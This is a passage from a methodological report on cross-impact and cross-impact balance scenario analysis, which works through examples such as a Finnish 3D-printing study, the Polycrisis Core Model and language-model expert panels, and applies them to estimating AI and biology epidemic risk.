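A single calculation for all the scenarios would be simpler in principle, but Roponen and Salo's workstations ran out of memory with tens of thousands of scenarios. The step-by-step version took 3.9 seconds on a laptop for 177,147 scenarios, partly because the experts had marked some pairs of descriptors as irrelevant to each other.

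Its disadvantage is that the results depend on the order of the descriptors, because later judgements cannot change the probabilities of earlier descriptors. In tests with eight three-state descriptors, changing the order shifted the scenario probabilities by a total of 1.3 to 2.7 percentage points. This effect is small, but the tests used coherent inputs, and the order could matter more when judgements conflict.

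The fit also doesn't determine how likely the combinations that no expert judged are. Many distributions usually match the pairwise answers equally well, and the program picks one close to the uniform distribution, in which all scenarios are equally likely. This choice is reasonable when nothing else is known, but it is an assumption, like a simulation's combination rule. Roponen and Salo describe a further calculation that searches the equally well-fitting distributions for the one that gives a chosen scenario the highest probability.

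### From scores to multipliers

In the 3D-printing study for the Finnish Defence Forces, the experts gave each pair of states a score V from −3 to +3, which was then converted to a multiplier. Roponen and Salo list the matching multipliers as 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 1, 1½, 2 and 3. These are rounded values of 2^(V/2), which runs from 0.35 to 2.83. Toro's Finnish thesis on contradictions in the same data, *Asiantuntija-arvioiden ristiriitojen käsittely ristivaikutusanalyysissä* (2022), gives the same formula. The exponent is worth checking when reusing the method, because 2^V would turn a score of +3 into a multiplier of 8.

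The scores made it easy for experts to give judgements that are impossible as probabilities. The experts gave a score of +2 to the Finnish 3D-printing industry keeping its present rate of growth if the global industry does. This score doubles a 50% chance to 100%, although it sounds moderate. Toro reports that the joint probabilities for this pair of descriptors add up to 1.156 instead of 1.

The next table applies Roponen and Salo's least-squares criterion to this one pair. Each cell gives the value implied by the experts' scores, followed by the repaired value.

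| If global growth… | Finnish growth slows | Finnish growth stays the same | Finnish growth speeds up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slows | 60% → 64% | 35% → 21% | 7% → 15% | 102% → 100% |
| stays the same | 21% → 12% | 100% → 80% | 14% → 8% | 135% → 100% |
| speeds up | 11% → 23% | 35% → 19% | 40% → 58% | 86% → 100% |

Besides trimming the totals, the repair reverses the relative strength of two of the experts' judgements. The experts thought that a global slowdown would make faster Finnish growth much less likely (a score of −3) and unchanged growth slightly less likely (−1). In the repaired row, faster growth is only 1.3 times less likely than its marginal probability, while unchanged growth is 2.4 times less likely.

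Toro instead kept the multipliers themselves as close as possible to the experts' values. They changed by 0.21 on average, but one fell by about 1.6. Toro warns that such a repair can reverse a judgement, for instance by changing a multiplier from 2/3 to 7/6. Sometimes a reversal is unavoidable. If experts say that one outcome makes every state of another descriptor more likely, at least one of those judgements must be dropped, because the states' probabilities must add up to 100%.

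Toro also calculated the scenario probabilities with and without this repair and found them very similar, with only 123 of the 177,147 changing by more than 0.1 percentage points. But those 123 changes add up to at least 15 percentage points, and an average scenario has a probability of less than 0.001%. The repair may not matter for the general picture, but it could matter a great deal when estimating the probability of one rare scenario.

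*Refining a probabilistic cross-impact methodology for scenario analysis* (Haapasalo, 2025) tested whether treating the experts' numbers as odds ratios would help. Odds ratios keep every probability below 100%, so no single answer can imply an impossible probability. But the numbers are no longer symmetric when they are applied to the initial odds, as Haapasalo's are. In the first laboratory example, one event multiplies the odds of the other by 2.25, while the second multiplies the odds of the first by 3.

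Haapasalo concluded that the change had no practical advantage. The two versions gave similar results for the most probable scenarios, which together made up 10% of the total probability, but significantly different results for the rest. The differences matter more for a study of catastrophes, because they mean that the probabilities of rare scenarios depend on a technical choice that the experts may not know about.

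### Results of the 3D-printing study

Roponen and Salo's main results concern the importance of 3D-printed spare parts to the Finnish military in 2035. The experts had given a 70% chance that the parts would have little importance in peacetime and a 45% chance that they would have little importance in a crisis. Roponen and Salo found a 41% chance that both would be true. Subtracting this from each of the experts' figures leaves a 29% chance that printed parts matter only in a crisis and a 4% chance that they matter only in peacetime.

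The study also found almost no chance that printed parts would become important if the military printed only individual items or had very few digital models to print from. Collecting models and setting up procedures takes considerable time and effort, so Roponen and Salo advise starting early if the military wants the option.

They then fixed the seven descriptors that the military doesn't control and watched how the other four changed. In the most likely combination (8.6% probability), printed parts were very likely to matter in a crisis but unlikely to matter in peacetime, so the military would have to train for something it rarely used. In a more pessimistic combination (2.3% probability), the industry stagnated and printed parts were unlikely to matter at all.

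These conclusions are believable because they depend on large differences and can be explained without the mathematics. For example, an army with no digital models cannot print many parts. The exact figures are less reliable. Repairing a single pair of descriptors moved some probabilities by 15 to 20 percentage points, so the 41% could easily have been 35% or 50% under another reasonable criterion.

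The scenarios are also no better than the experts' starting estimates. *Technology forecasting with a probabilistic cross-impact method* (Laurila, 2023) used the same approach to calculate the probabilities of 2,187 scenarios for drones in Finland in 2040. Everybody owns a drone in nine of the ten most likely scenarios, mainly because the expert panel gave this outcome a 60% chance and the program holds such estimates fixed. If the panel was wrong, the scenario probabilities are wrong too, even if they are coherent. Similarly, forecasters' estimates of epidemic risk can differ by a factor of 200. Each forecaster could build a coherent matrix around their own estimate, but most of the matrices would be badly wrong.

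## Finding self-consistent scenarios without probabilities

Cross-impact balance analysis (CIB) requires only judgements about which developments encourage which others. Forecasters may agree on these even when their estimates of epidemic risk differ by a factor of 200. Weimer-Jehle developed the method in 2001 for a study of Europe's electricity markets and published it in 2006 (Weimer-Jehle, 2023, *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*). Researchers have since applied it to subjects including childhood obesity and the Iran nuclear deal, and have used it to re-examine climate scenarios.

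Weimer-Jehle justifies the method by arguing that people cannot do this work in their heads. Ten factors have 90 possible influences on one another, and about half of these usually matter. If each factor has three possible outcomes, there are 59,049 combinations. Psychological experiments suggest that people can keep track of about seven interacting things at once, possibly fewer. A computer can test every combination against the same simple rule.

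### Scoring the influences

Experts score each influence from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). The example below has three descriptors with two states each. AI guidance for laboratory work is limited or strong, robotic laboratories are closed or open to unvetted customers, and checks on laboratory orders are weak or strict. These descriptors resemble events A, R and S in the five-event study, but the scores are invented. Each row shows how one state affects the states in the columns.

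| | AI limited | AI strong | Labs closed | Labs open | Checks weak | Checks strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI limited** | – | – | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| **AI strong** | – | – | −2 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| **Labs closed** | +1 | −1 | – | – | +1 | −1 |
| **Labs open** | −1 | +1 | – | – | −1 | +1 |
| **Checks weak** | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | – | – |
| **Checks strict** | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | – | – |

Each pair of scores adds up to zero, so experts who say what a development encourages must also say what it discourages. This convention does not restrict the results, because only the difference between the two scores matters, and adding 1 to both would not change it.

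Here, open laboratories promote strict checks, and strict checks promote closed laboratories. CIB allows such feedback because its scores describe causal influences, so the symmetry test does not apply.

### Testing every scenario

To test a scenario, a program adds up the scores that its states give to every state of each descriptor. Kemp-Benedict, Carlsen and Kartha (2019), in *Large-scale scenarios as ‘boundary conditions’*, set out the mathematics. In slightly simplified notation, the total for state s of descriptor j is

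θⱼ(s) = Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, s),

where zᵢ is the state of descriptor i in the scenario, Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, s) is the score that this state gives to s, and the sum covers every descriptor except j. A scenario is self-consistent if, for every descriptor, no other state has a higher total than the one in the scenario. A tie is enough to pass.

One scenario combines strong AI, open laboratories and strict checks. Strong AI scores +1, from open laboratories, while limited AI scores −1. Open laboratories score +1 (+2 from strong AI and −1 from strict checks), while closed laboratories score −1. Strict checks score +2 (+1 from strong AI and +1 from open laboratories), while weak checks score −2. Each state in the scenario scores higher than its alternative, so the scenario is self-consistent.

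If checks are weak instead, the total for open laboratories rises to +3, but the scenario fails because strict checks still have a total of +2 and weak checks −2. The next table gives the totals for the states in each of the eight scenarios. In this example, the two states of a descriptor always have opposite totals, so a scenario passes if none of its totals is negative.

| Scenario (AI, laboratories, checks) | AI total | Laboratories total | Checks total | Self-consistent? |
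|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, open, strict | +1 | +1 | +2 | Yes |
| Strong, open, weak | +1 | +3 | −2 | No |
| Strong, closed, strict | −1 | −1 | 0 | No |
| Strong, closed, weak | −1 | −3 | 0 | No |
| Limited, open, strict | −1 | −2 | 0 | No |
| Limited, open, weak | −1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Limited, closed, strict | +1 | +2 | −2 | No |
| Limited, closed, weak | +1 | 0 | +2 | Yes, by a tie |

Two scenarios are self-consistent. One of them, limited-closed-weak, qualifies only because limited AI favors closed laboratories exactly as strongly as weak checks favor open ones.

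The totals have no unit. Kemp-Benedict and colleagues note that multiplying every score that affects one descriptor by the same number leaves the set of self-consistent scenarios unchanged. A total of +2 therefore does not mean twice the probability of a total of +1.

### From unstable scenarios to stable ones

The program can also work out where each of the other six scenarios leads. It replaces losing states with winning ones, recalculates the totals and repeats until nothing changes. Weimer-Jehle calls this process succession. Analysts have to choose an updating rule, which can replace every losing state at once or only the one furthest behind the winning state for its descriptor. In the table below, tied descriptors keep their current states.

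| Starting scenario | Changing all at once | Changing one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, open, weak | Strong-open-strict | Strong-open-strict |
| Strong, closed, weak | Strong-open-strict | Strong-open-strict |
| Limited, open, weak | Strong-open-strict | Strong-open-strict |
| Limited, closed, strict | Limited-closed-weak | Limited-closed-weak |
| Limited, open, strict | Endless cycle | Limited-closed-weak |
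| Strong, closed, strict | Endless cycle | Either, depending on which descriptor changes first |

With strict checks, the endless cycle alternates between strong AI guidance with closed laboratories and weaker guidance with open ones. Strong guidance opens the laboratories while closed laboratories weaken the guidance, and both changes reverse at the next step.

The scenarios that lead to a stable scenario form its *basin of attraction*, and the number of scenarios in the basin is the stable scenario's *weight*. The updating rule doesn't affect which scenarios are self-consistent, but it can change their weights considerably. For example, the basin of limited-closed-weak, including that scenario itself, contains two scenarios when all descriptors change at once and three or four when they change one at a time.

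### The most dangerous scenario disappears

Strong-open-weak is the most dangerous of the eight scenarios, because it combines capable AI with unvetted laboratories and leaves orders largely unchecked. CIB rejects it because strong AI and open laboratories both push governments towards strict checks. But governments might take years to pass a law. If weak checks lasted five more years and the risk of an epidemic were 1% a year, the chance of one before the world reached the stable scenario would be about 5%.

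The updating steps don't represent any length of time, so they cannot show such a delay. *Mapping Pathways Through the Polycrisis* (2025), a report on a webinar about a much larger CIB study, describes succession as "an analogue of time" rather than a model of it.

Listing the scenarios that narrowly fail would not help much either. Strong-open-weak, the dangerous scenario, fails by four points (+2 against −2), while strong-closed-strict and limited-open-weak never fail by more than two on any descriptor. Relaxing the rule by two points would therefore admit those two and still exclude the dangerous one. The size of the gap reflects how strongly the other descriptors push, not how quickly the lagging one responds. Risk analysts should look for scenarios that fail on a slow-moving descriptor, such as legislation, and estimate how long they could last.

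Kemp-Benedict and colleagues propose testing each stable scenario against small disturbances. The program lets a descriptor move to any state whose total is within a chosen threshold of the highest total, then updates as usual and records where the scenario ends up. In their invented example about trade, security and economic growth, four of 36 scenarios were self-consistent, but a threshold of three points merged those four into two.

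In the AI example, limited-closed-weak fails this test at a threshold of zero. Open and closed laboratories are tied, so a few companies could open theirs without any outside pressure. Open laboratories then promote strong AI, and the checks become strict only after that, so the world passes through strong-open-weak on its way from one stable scenario to the other. Strong-open-strict passes the test at any threshold below two points.

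The rejection of strong-open-weak also depends on whether AI would strengthen or weaken checks, which is one of the guessed cells in the five-event study and has hardly any evidence behind it. If strong AI promoted weak rather than strict checks by 1, the two influences on the checks would cancel out, and strong-open-weak would survive because the scores would tie.

Adding the epidemic as a fourth descriptor causes a worse problem. Suppose strong AI, open laboratories and weak checks each score +1 for an epidemic and −1 for no epidemic. In strong-open-weak, the totals would be +3 and −3, so CIB would select the epidemic even if its real chance were 1% a year. The scores reflect what makes an epidemic more likely but not how unlikely it was to begin with. Analysts could add a constant counterweight, but the method provides no way to determine its size, and a large one would remove the epidemic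 from every scenario. It is better to leave rare catastrophes out of a CIB matrix and estimate their probability in each scenario separately.

### The Polycrisis Core Model

The study discussed in that webinar is the Polycrisis Core Model, which the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, built to explore how global crises interact. *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) describes version 2.5, which has 11 descriptors, including the economy, energy, health and world order, with 45 states in total. The team made more than 1,800 judgements about how these states would influence one another in 2040, drawing on data, published studies and expert knowledge.

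Eleven of the 4.05 million possible scenarios were self-consistent. Nine are similar futures of poverty, inequality and authoritarian politics, which the team groups as "Illiberal Decline". The other two are "Mad Max", a general collapse, and "Hope", which combines strong democracy, low violence, guided economic growth and breakthroughs in clean energy and food production.

| Outcome in version 2.5 | Self-consistent scenarios | Scenarios that lead there | Share of all scenarios |
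|---|---|---|---|
| Illiberal Decline | 9 | 3.04 million | 75% |
| Mad Max | 1 | 540,000 | 13% |
| Hope | 1 | 11,000 | 0.3% |
| None of these | – | 460,000 | 11% |

The last row is the total minus the published weights. The scenarios in that row probably end in cycles, because version 2.5 changes every losing descriptor at once.

The model is too coarse for a study of AI and biology. Its single descriptor for information technology distinguishes only limited, managed and unmanaged rollouts, and its health descriptor measures only the overall burden of disease. In the Mad Max scenario, the burden of disease is high but the rollout of information technology is limited, so a surge in AI does not cause that collapse. The model is more useful here for testing what CIB results mean.

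### Are stable scenarios the most probable?

Homer-Dixon and colleagues argue that the 11 scenarios are "the world's most probable futures" because they are stable and would persist. However, *Pathways to the Hope Attractor* (Homer-Dixon, 2026), a presentation of the latest version of the model, places the present state of the world among the roughly four million unstable scenarios. By this argument, the only scenario known to have occurred would have been improbable.

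A stable scenario would be hard to leave, but its probability in 2040 also depends on where the world starts and how fast it changes. The world might be unable to reach a stable scenario by then, and it could stay in an unstable one for decades if the slowest parts to change were institutions or power stations.

The weights are not probabilities either, because they count every starting scenario equally and the world has only one starting point. According to the latest version, the present world leads to a "Deterioration" scenario unless people intervene, no matter how many other starting scenarios lead to "Hope". The weights also depend on how finely analysts divide the descriptors. If they split one state into two similar ones, every scenario that contained it would count twice.

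Nine of the 11 scenarios pass by the narrowest possible margin, with a consistency value of zero. This means that at least one descriptor in each is tied between states. Two of the nine, for instance, differ only in warming by 2100, which is between 2.5 and 4°C in one and above 4°C in the other. Because the other ten descriptors are the same, each warming level gets the same total in both scenarios, and both scenarios can pass only if the two levels' totals are equal. The model therefore gives no basis for choosing between them. Merging scenarios that differ in a single descriptor leaves six distinct outcomes.

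These ties matter less for the general picture, because changing one score would often replace one version of Illiberal Decline with another. Hope has the largest margin of the 11, at two points. That supports the team's view that Hope would be hard to dislodge once reached, but the margin does not measure the chance of reaching it.

Another weakness is that a higher score in this model means more confidence that an influence exists, not a stronger influence as in the AI example. A weak effect that everyone accepts could therefore score 3 and a powerful but disputed one only 1, so the weak effect would count for more when the scores are added. Homer-Dixon and colleagues expect errors in the matrix to be mostly unbiased and to cancel out, but this error would not cancel out if the largest effects were also the least certain, as they may well be for new technologies.

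### Newer versions of the model

Homer-Dixon has presented the results several times since version 2.5, and the size of Hope's basin has changed each time. The November 2025 figures come from the webinar report, and the April 2026 figures come from Homer-Dixon's *Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0* (2026).

| Date | Self-consistent scenarios | Scenarios that lead to collapse | Scenarios that lead to Hope |
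|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 (version 2.5) | 11 | 540,000 | 11,000 |
| November 2025 (webinar) | 11 | About 500,000 | About 100,000 |
| April 2026 (version 3.0) | 11 | 688,000 | 52,000 |
| August 2026 | 10 | 677,000 | 67,000 |

Part of the reason is the updating rule. Version 3.0 changes one descriptor at a time and permits only certain moves, because some jumps between states are impossible. Homer-Dixon said at the webinar that these rules "make a difference to outcomes". Some scores must also have changed, because the sum of the scores within the Hope scenario rose from 81 to 85 between versions 2.5 and 3.0. The scenario's states stayed essentially the same, and the updating rule doesn't affect that sum.

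The count varies ninefold within a year, so it should not influence estimates of how likely a good future is. The existence of a Hope scenario is a more reliable result because one appears in every version.

The claims about probability have become more cautious. The August 2026 presentation calls each of the ten scenarios "stable, and therefore plausible", though it still concludes that most of humanity's likely futures are bad. Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*, a general explanation of the method, refers to "possible stable futures", and the mathematics can't support a stronger claim. Even "plausible" misleads readers who take it to mean that the other four million scenarios are implausible. Weimer-Jehle lists as one limit of CIB that it studies people's mental models of reality, not reality itself.

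### Language models as the expert panel

A matrix with 1,832 scores takes a team months to fill. Homer-Dixon reports that his team taught Anthropic's model Claude how the Polycrisis Core Model works and asked it to produce its own scores with justifications, which took eight hours. Claude matched 40% of the team's scores exactly and came within one point on 86%. Its matrix had six self-consistent scenarios, five of them bad and one nearly identical to Hope.

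This agreement is less impressive if most scores are close to zero. Two people who picked every score at random from −1, 0 and +1 would match exactly 33% of the time and come within one point 78% of the time. Hope's reappearance is more interesting because it suggests that this scenario does not depend on the team's exact scores. But Claude used the team's descriptors and states, and anyone who assumes that good developments promote one another will find that a scenario in which nearly everything goes well is stable.

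*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) uses a language model to carry out an entire study of Germany's energy transition from 2025 to 2050. A single model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, played five experts with different specialities, such as policy, technology and public behaviour. Ross and Ross instructed the model to have the experts argue, avoid agreeing too quickly, and then settle on one answer with reasons. The simulated panel chose 15 descriptors with three states each, which gives about 14 million possible scenarios.

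The panel gave every cell of the matrix a score and a separate confidence level from 1 to 5, which is better than combining the two in one number. A program then ran the matrix 10,000 times in five-year steps. In each run it varied the scores at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points for the most confident judgements and 1.5 for the least confident. It increased the variation for later years and also added random shocks. An outcome that depends on a tie will appear in some runs and not in others, whereas a single calculation would not distinguish it from more robust outcomes.

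The share of runs in which Germany's emissions were in line with net zero rose towards 2050. The model role-played ten stakeholders, who picked one of four pathways, and then three modelling specialists, who turned it into figures such as carbon prices. The chosen pathway reaches net zero with little hydrogen, and climate policy becomes strict in 2045.

This is not a forecast. The stakeholder panel had instructions to prefer pathways that reach net zero by 2050. Policy tightened in 2045 because of a random draw, which was used because the panel had decided that policy strictness should change partly by chance. Ross and Ross warn that the results depend on the set-up and that a self-consistent scenario may still make an incoherent story.

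Ross and Ross did not test whether the simulated experts judge as well as real ones, either by comparing the matrix with one from a human panel or by checking the scores against events. They describe their approach as a "Glass Box" validation standard because anyone can read the transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words. The transcripts show the reasons the model gave for a score, which helps in finding mistakes, but the model can give a fluent reason for a wrong score. The confidence intervals around the shares cover only the sampling error of 10,000 runs, at most about one percentage point either way, and do not account for errors in the scores.

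The confidence levels need a separate test, because they determine how much the scores vary. If the model's level-5 judgements are no more accurate than its level-1 judgements, the simulation varies the wrong cells. The five simulated experts also don't provide five independent opinions. They share the same training, so they are likely to overlook the same things, and they disagree because they were instructed to. Ross and Ross mention that a different model could play each expert. This would help somewhat, but models trained on much of the same text will still make some of the same errors.

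A fair trial would give a human panel and several language models the same descriptors, collect their scores separately and compare which scenarios turn out to be self-consistent. Repeating each model's workshop several times would show how much of the difference is noise. Ross and Ross expect their approach to take days instead of months, a major advantage given how fast AI changes. Analysts could use a model to draft and update the matrix, and ask human experts only for the few scores that decide whether a dangerous scenario is self-consistent, such as the effect of strong AI on checks.

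## Representing three-way interactions and change over time

An ordinary matrix has no cell for the joint effect of AI guidance (event A) and unvetted robotic laboratories (event R) on the risk of an epidemic (event H), so neither human experts nor a language model can enter an estimate for it. The matrix also has no dates except the common deadline, so a law passed a month after a dangerous advance in AI counts the same as one passed three years after it.

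### Two worlds with the same matrix

Suppose A and R are independent and each has a 50% chance, so all four combinations are equally likely. The risks below are the ones used to introduce compounding. In the "additive" world, each event adds to the risk separately, and in the "combination" world, the events are dangerous only together.

| | Neither | Only A | Only R | Both | Overall risk of H | Risk if A happens | Risk if R happens |
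|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive world | 1% | 3% | 3% | 5% | 12%/4 = 3% | 8%/2 = 4% | 8%/2 = 4% |
| Combination world | 2% | 2% | 2% | 6% | 12%/4 = 3% | 8%/2 = 4% | 8%/2 = 4% |

The other cells also match. In both worlds, the chance of A given H is 50% × 4%/3%, or 67%, the chance of R given H is the same, and A and R have no effect on each other. The two matrices are therefore identical. Both are coherent, so the range and symmetry tests cannot distinguish the two worlds.

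The same matrix fits any risk with both events from 4% to 8%, the range calculated earlier, and each value determines the other risks.

| Risk with both | Risk with one alone | Risk with neither | Extra risk from the combination | Risk that R adds if A has happened | Risk that R adds if A has not happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 0% | −4 points | 0 points | 4 points |
| 5% | 3% | 1% | 0 points | 2 points | 2 points |
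| 6% | 2% | 2% | 4 points | 4 points | 0 points |
| 8% | 0% | 4% | 12 points | 8 points | −4 points |

The 5.3% from a program that multiplies odds ratios is only one of the possibilities.

The last two columns matter most to a regulator. They average 2 points in every row, so the matrix shows how much risk R adds when nobody knows whether A will happen. That may be enough for a regulator who has to decide about R now. But if the links are causal, preventing R once A has happened removes 2 points of risk in the additive world and 4 in the combination world. A ban on unvetted laboratories that took effect only when A happened would therefore work as well as a permanent ban in the combination world, but provide only half the benefit of one in the additive world.

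The range narrows considerably under the modest assumption that neither event ever lowers the risk. The risk with one event alone must then be at least as high as the risk with neither, so the risk with both is at most 6%. The combination world is then the most dangerous one that fits the matrix.

### How much the pairs leave out

The amount of information that must be assumed grows quickly with the number of events. The five-event study has 32 scenarios. Their probabilities must add up to 100%, so specifying them all takes 31 independent numbers. The five marginal probabilities and ten pairwise probabilities supply 15 of these, and the other 16 depend on assumptions.

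The Finnish 3D-printing study had 495 possible multipliers for its 177,147 scenarios, but only 220 of them are independent once the marginal probabilities are known. Together with the marginal probabilities, these supply 242 of the 177,146 numbers needed to give every scenario a probability. Roponen and Salo describe this as a limit of every cross-impact technique, because the number of scenarios grows faster than the number of pairs as factors are added.

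Gordon concedes that the important interactions in the real world may involve three or more events, but warns that if a study included them, "the complexity of judgment collection would grow tremendously". Asking how every pair of events jointly affects every other event takes 360 questions for ten events and 29,640 for forty. At two minutes per question, that is 12 hours for ten events and 988 for forty. In theory, one joint probability for each group of three would be enough. That cuts the work to a third, but forty events would still take an impractical 329 hours.

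Gordon's claim that running the matrix accounts for higher-order relationships is true only for chains of pairwise effects, not for joint effects.

### Adding the joint effect

An analyst who suspects that A and R are worse together can add "A and R both happen" to the list as a separate event. A program that draws events in random order should not draw this one, because it could then produce a run in which the combined event happens but A does not. Instead, it should mark the combined event as having happened once A and R have both happened.

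The other danger is double counting. The 4% risk given A already includes the half of those futures in which R also happens. If the analyst keeps the 4% figures for A and R and enters 6% for the combined event, the program multiplies the odds of H by 1.35, by 1.35 again and then by 2.06, which gives a risk of 10.4% instead of 6%. The pairwise answers already collected can't be used to avoid this. The analyst has to start from the risk with neither event, then ask for the risk with A but not R and the risk with R but not A.

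Even then, the combined event's odds ratio is easy to misread. In the combination world it is 3.1, as expected. In the additive world the two events' effects add, but the ratio is 0.56, which looks as if the events partly offset each other.

It is usually better to ask the expert directly for the chance of H if A and R both happen. In the example, that one answer determines all four risks. An answer of 6% corresponds to the combination world, while an answer below 4% or above 8% contradicts the earlier judgements and should be checked with the expert. Roponen and Salo consider collecting such answers for every group of three infeasible in most studies, but say that individual answers would be straightforward to add to their optimisation.

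Analysts therefore need to choose which combinations to ask about. Two kinds seem most worth including. In one, each event supplies what the other lacks, as when AI provides the knowledge and a robot does the physical work. In the other, one event defeats a safeguard against another. Desktop machines (M), for example, could let users avoid the suppliers that strict legal checks (S) cover. In the five-event study, H has six pairs of possible causes, so analysts could easily ask about all six. In a forty-event study, the choice would matter much more, and analysts would still not ask about combinations that nobody suspects.

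The existing estimates already limit how high the risk of H can be if both A and R happen. Forecasters put the risk of H at 0.7% if A happens, so the risk with both events cannot exceed 0.7% divided by the chance of R given A. If that chance is 40%, the limit is 1.75%. The true figure is probably well below the limit, which assumes that A carries no risk of H without R. Forecasters may also overreact when they are asked to imagine a new capability, as the virology forecasts suggested, and here they would have to imagine two.

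### Full tables and ranges

For the few events that matter most, experts can fill in a table with one probability for every combination of causes, as in a Bayesian network. H has four possible causes in the five-event study, so its table has 16 entries. With nine causes it would have 512 entries, which would take 17 hours of questions, and many of the combinations would be hard to picture. Analysts can keep the table small by treating some causes as irrelevant once the others are known. Salo and colleagues similarly suggest that if the harm depends mainly on two or three factors, experts can estimate it for each pair or triplet of outcomes instead of for every scenario.

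They also mention formulas that calculate the harm from the outcomes, with a weight for each factor. These reduce the number of questions to ask, but a formula with one weight per factor brings back the original problem because it fixes how the factors combine. It is also worth checking where a finished table came from. Roponen and Salo's study produced tables that give the chance of each printing cost for different outcomes of earlier factors. The tables look like expert judgements about combinations, but a program calculated them from judgements about pairs.

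If nobody can answer questions about combinations, the result should be given as a range, which can still be enough to make a decision. Suppose that once A has happened, preventing R is worthwhile only if it removes more than 3 percentage points of risk. In the two-world example, it does so whenever the risk with both events is above 5.5%. The expert only has to say whether that risk seems more likely to be above or below 5.5%, and even this question would be unnecessary if the whole range were on one side.

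Studies without probabilities can also include joint effects. In Ross and Ross's simulated study of German energy, fast permitting promotes a strong electricity grid, and the score for that influence rises by 1 when public acceptance is also high. This rule is easy to explain and adds only one judgement. It can change which scenarios are self-consistent, but it cannot be used to measure how much risk a combination adds, because the scores have no unit.

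For AI and biology, the best use of effort seems to be asking directly about a few suspected combinations and filling in a full table for the catastrophe if it has no more than four causes. Ranges can cover the rest.

### The same scenario with different dates

Suppose the annual risk of an epidemic is 0.1% before A happens, 0.5% afterwards if there are no strict checks on laboratory orders, and 0.2% with checks. A happens at the start of 2028. The total risk from 2027 to 2030 depends on when the checks begin. (The figures are invented, and simple addition is accurate enough for risks this small.)

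| Checks take effect | Risk of an epidemic, 2027–2030 |
|---|---|
| Start of 2028 | 0.7% |
| Start of 2029 | 1.0% |
| Start of 2030 | 1.3% |
| End of 2030 | 1.6% |

All four rows count as the same scenario in a five-event matrix because A and S both happen by the deadline in each, even though the risk more than doubles from the first row to the last. For a similar reason, cross-impact balance analysis discarded the scenario with strong AI, open laboratories and weak checks as unstable, although the world could spend years in it.

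In Gordon and Hayward's 1968 version of cross-impact analysis, the size of an effect depended partly on how much time had passed since the event that caused it. Gordon calls the undated approach "a slice of time" and mentions early experiments at the Institute for the Future that used time series instead.

The simplest way to include dates is to replace an event with a descriptor for when it happens. Roponen and Salo's method allows this. Event A could have three states: by the end of 2028, in 2029 or 2030, and after 2030 or never. If all five events had three states, the study would have 243 scenarios instead of 32, and experts would judge 90 multipliers instead of ten.

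Dates alone do not solve the problem, because the effect of delay is itself a three-way interaction. A late law does little harm if A never happens and a lot if A happens early, so no pairwise cell can record its effect on H. Analysts can use pairwise judgements for the dates of A, R, M and S, then calculate the risk of an epidemic in each scenario from annual risks, as in the table above. Experts would need to supply only a few annual figures.

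### Feedback

Gordon's matrix for n events has n² − n cells because it leaves out each event's effect on itself. This omission is serious for AI because better AI can speed up the research that produces the next improvement, and a single yes-or-no event cannot represent that feedback.

A descriptor with several levels can represent accelerating AI progress if the study moves forward one year at a time. Suppose AI has a 20% chance each year of rising from its present level to level 1. If progress does not speed up, the chance of then rising from level 1 to level 2 is also 20% a year, and AI has an 18% chance of reaching level 2 within four years. If reaching level 1 doubles the annual chance of the next step to 40%, the four-year figure becomes 31%. When an expert gives a single probability for level 2, the analyst cannot tell whether it includes this acceleration, but can find out by asking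 for the two annual chances separately.

Using separate years also resolves the conflict between the two judgements about unvetted laboratories and a strict law. Unvetted laboratories in 2028 can make the law more likely in 2029, and the law can then make unvetted laboratories less likely in 2030. This requires events to be reversible. A laboratory that took unvetted orders in 2028 might refuse them in 2030, so R must describe the situation in a given year, not whether it has ever occurred.

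For five events, modelling the change from one year to the next takes 25 judgements, including each event's effect on its own future. Experts can give these judgements once if the links stay the same, but the three steps from 2027 to 2030 need 75 if the links change every year. Each year may also depend on combinations of events in the year before, which pairwise judgements don't represent.

System dynamics may suit gradual changes better, because it tracks quantities that accumulate and feed back on one another, such as the number of robotic laboratories in use. Gordon describes a method that combines system dynamics with a time-dependent form of cross-impact analysis. John Stover first tried this method in a 1975 simulation of Uruguay's economy. Gordon argues that adding a cross-impact matrix to a system-dynamics model brings in outside events that might change the model's structure. In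 a study of AI and biology, the system-dynamics model could track the spread of robotic laboratories and the quality of AI advice, while the matrix handled sudden events such as a new law or a near miss. The combined model is considerably harder to build and explain than a matrix alone, and its growth rates would also need evidence.

### Matrices that change between periods

The links between technologies may change over time. For example, AI might make robotic laboratories slightly more common while it can only give advice, but much more common once it can run a whole experiment. Analysts can use one matrix for the period before AI passes a stated threshold and another for the period after. The later matrix deserves less confidence because experts have to judge conditions that nobody has experienced yet.

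Ross and Ross's German study handles part of this. The random variation in the scores is one and a half times as large in 2050 as in 2025, and some shocks persist, so a shock in 2035 still has some effect in 2040. But apart from the rule about permitting, the central scores, which are the best estimates of how the factors affect one another, stay the same for the whole 25 years. Ross and Ross acknowledge that their approach doesn't explicitly model breaks in how a system works, and they think doing so would require fundamental changes to the method.

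It also represents delays poorly. Within each five-year period, the program keeps updating the factors until they stop changing. If strong AI promoted strict checks in such a model, the checks would usually follow within the same period, even if a real legislature would take longer to pass them.

Ross and Ross let some factors, including policy strictness, change only between periods. These factors change with fixed probabilities, so their timing doesn't respond to the rest of the scenario. For laws on AI and biology, the probability of stricter checks in each period should depend on what has already happened, including whether AI has passed a dangerous threshold.

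### A model of cascading catastrophes

Undheim and Ahmad (2024), in *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, tried to work out how many catastrophes in quick succession would put humanity on a path to extinction. They wrote five stories that end badly by 2075: runaway AI, an escape of synthetic organisms, climate collapse, a world war, and a long boom that ends in a crash. They then translated each story into changes in the growth of 19 indicators, including world GDP, patents, military spending and obesity. Their model doesn't use a cross-impact matrix or probabilities.

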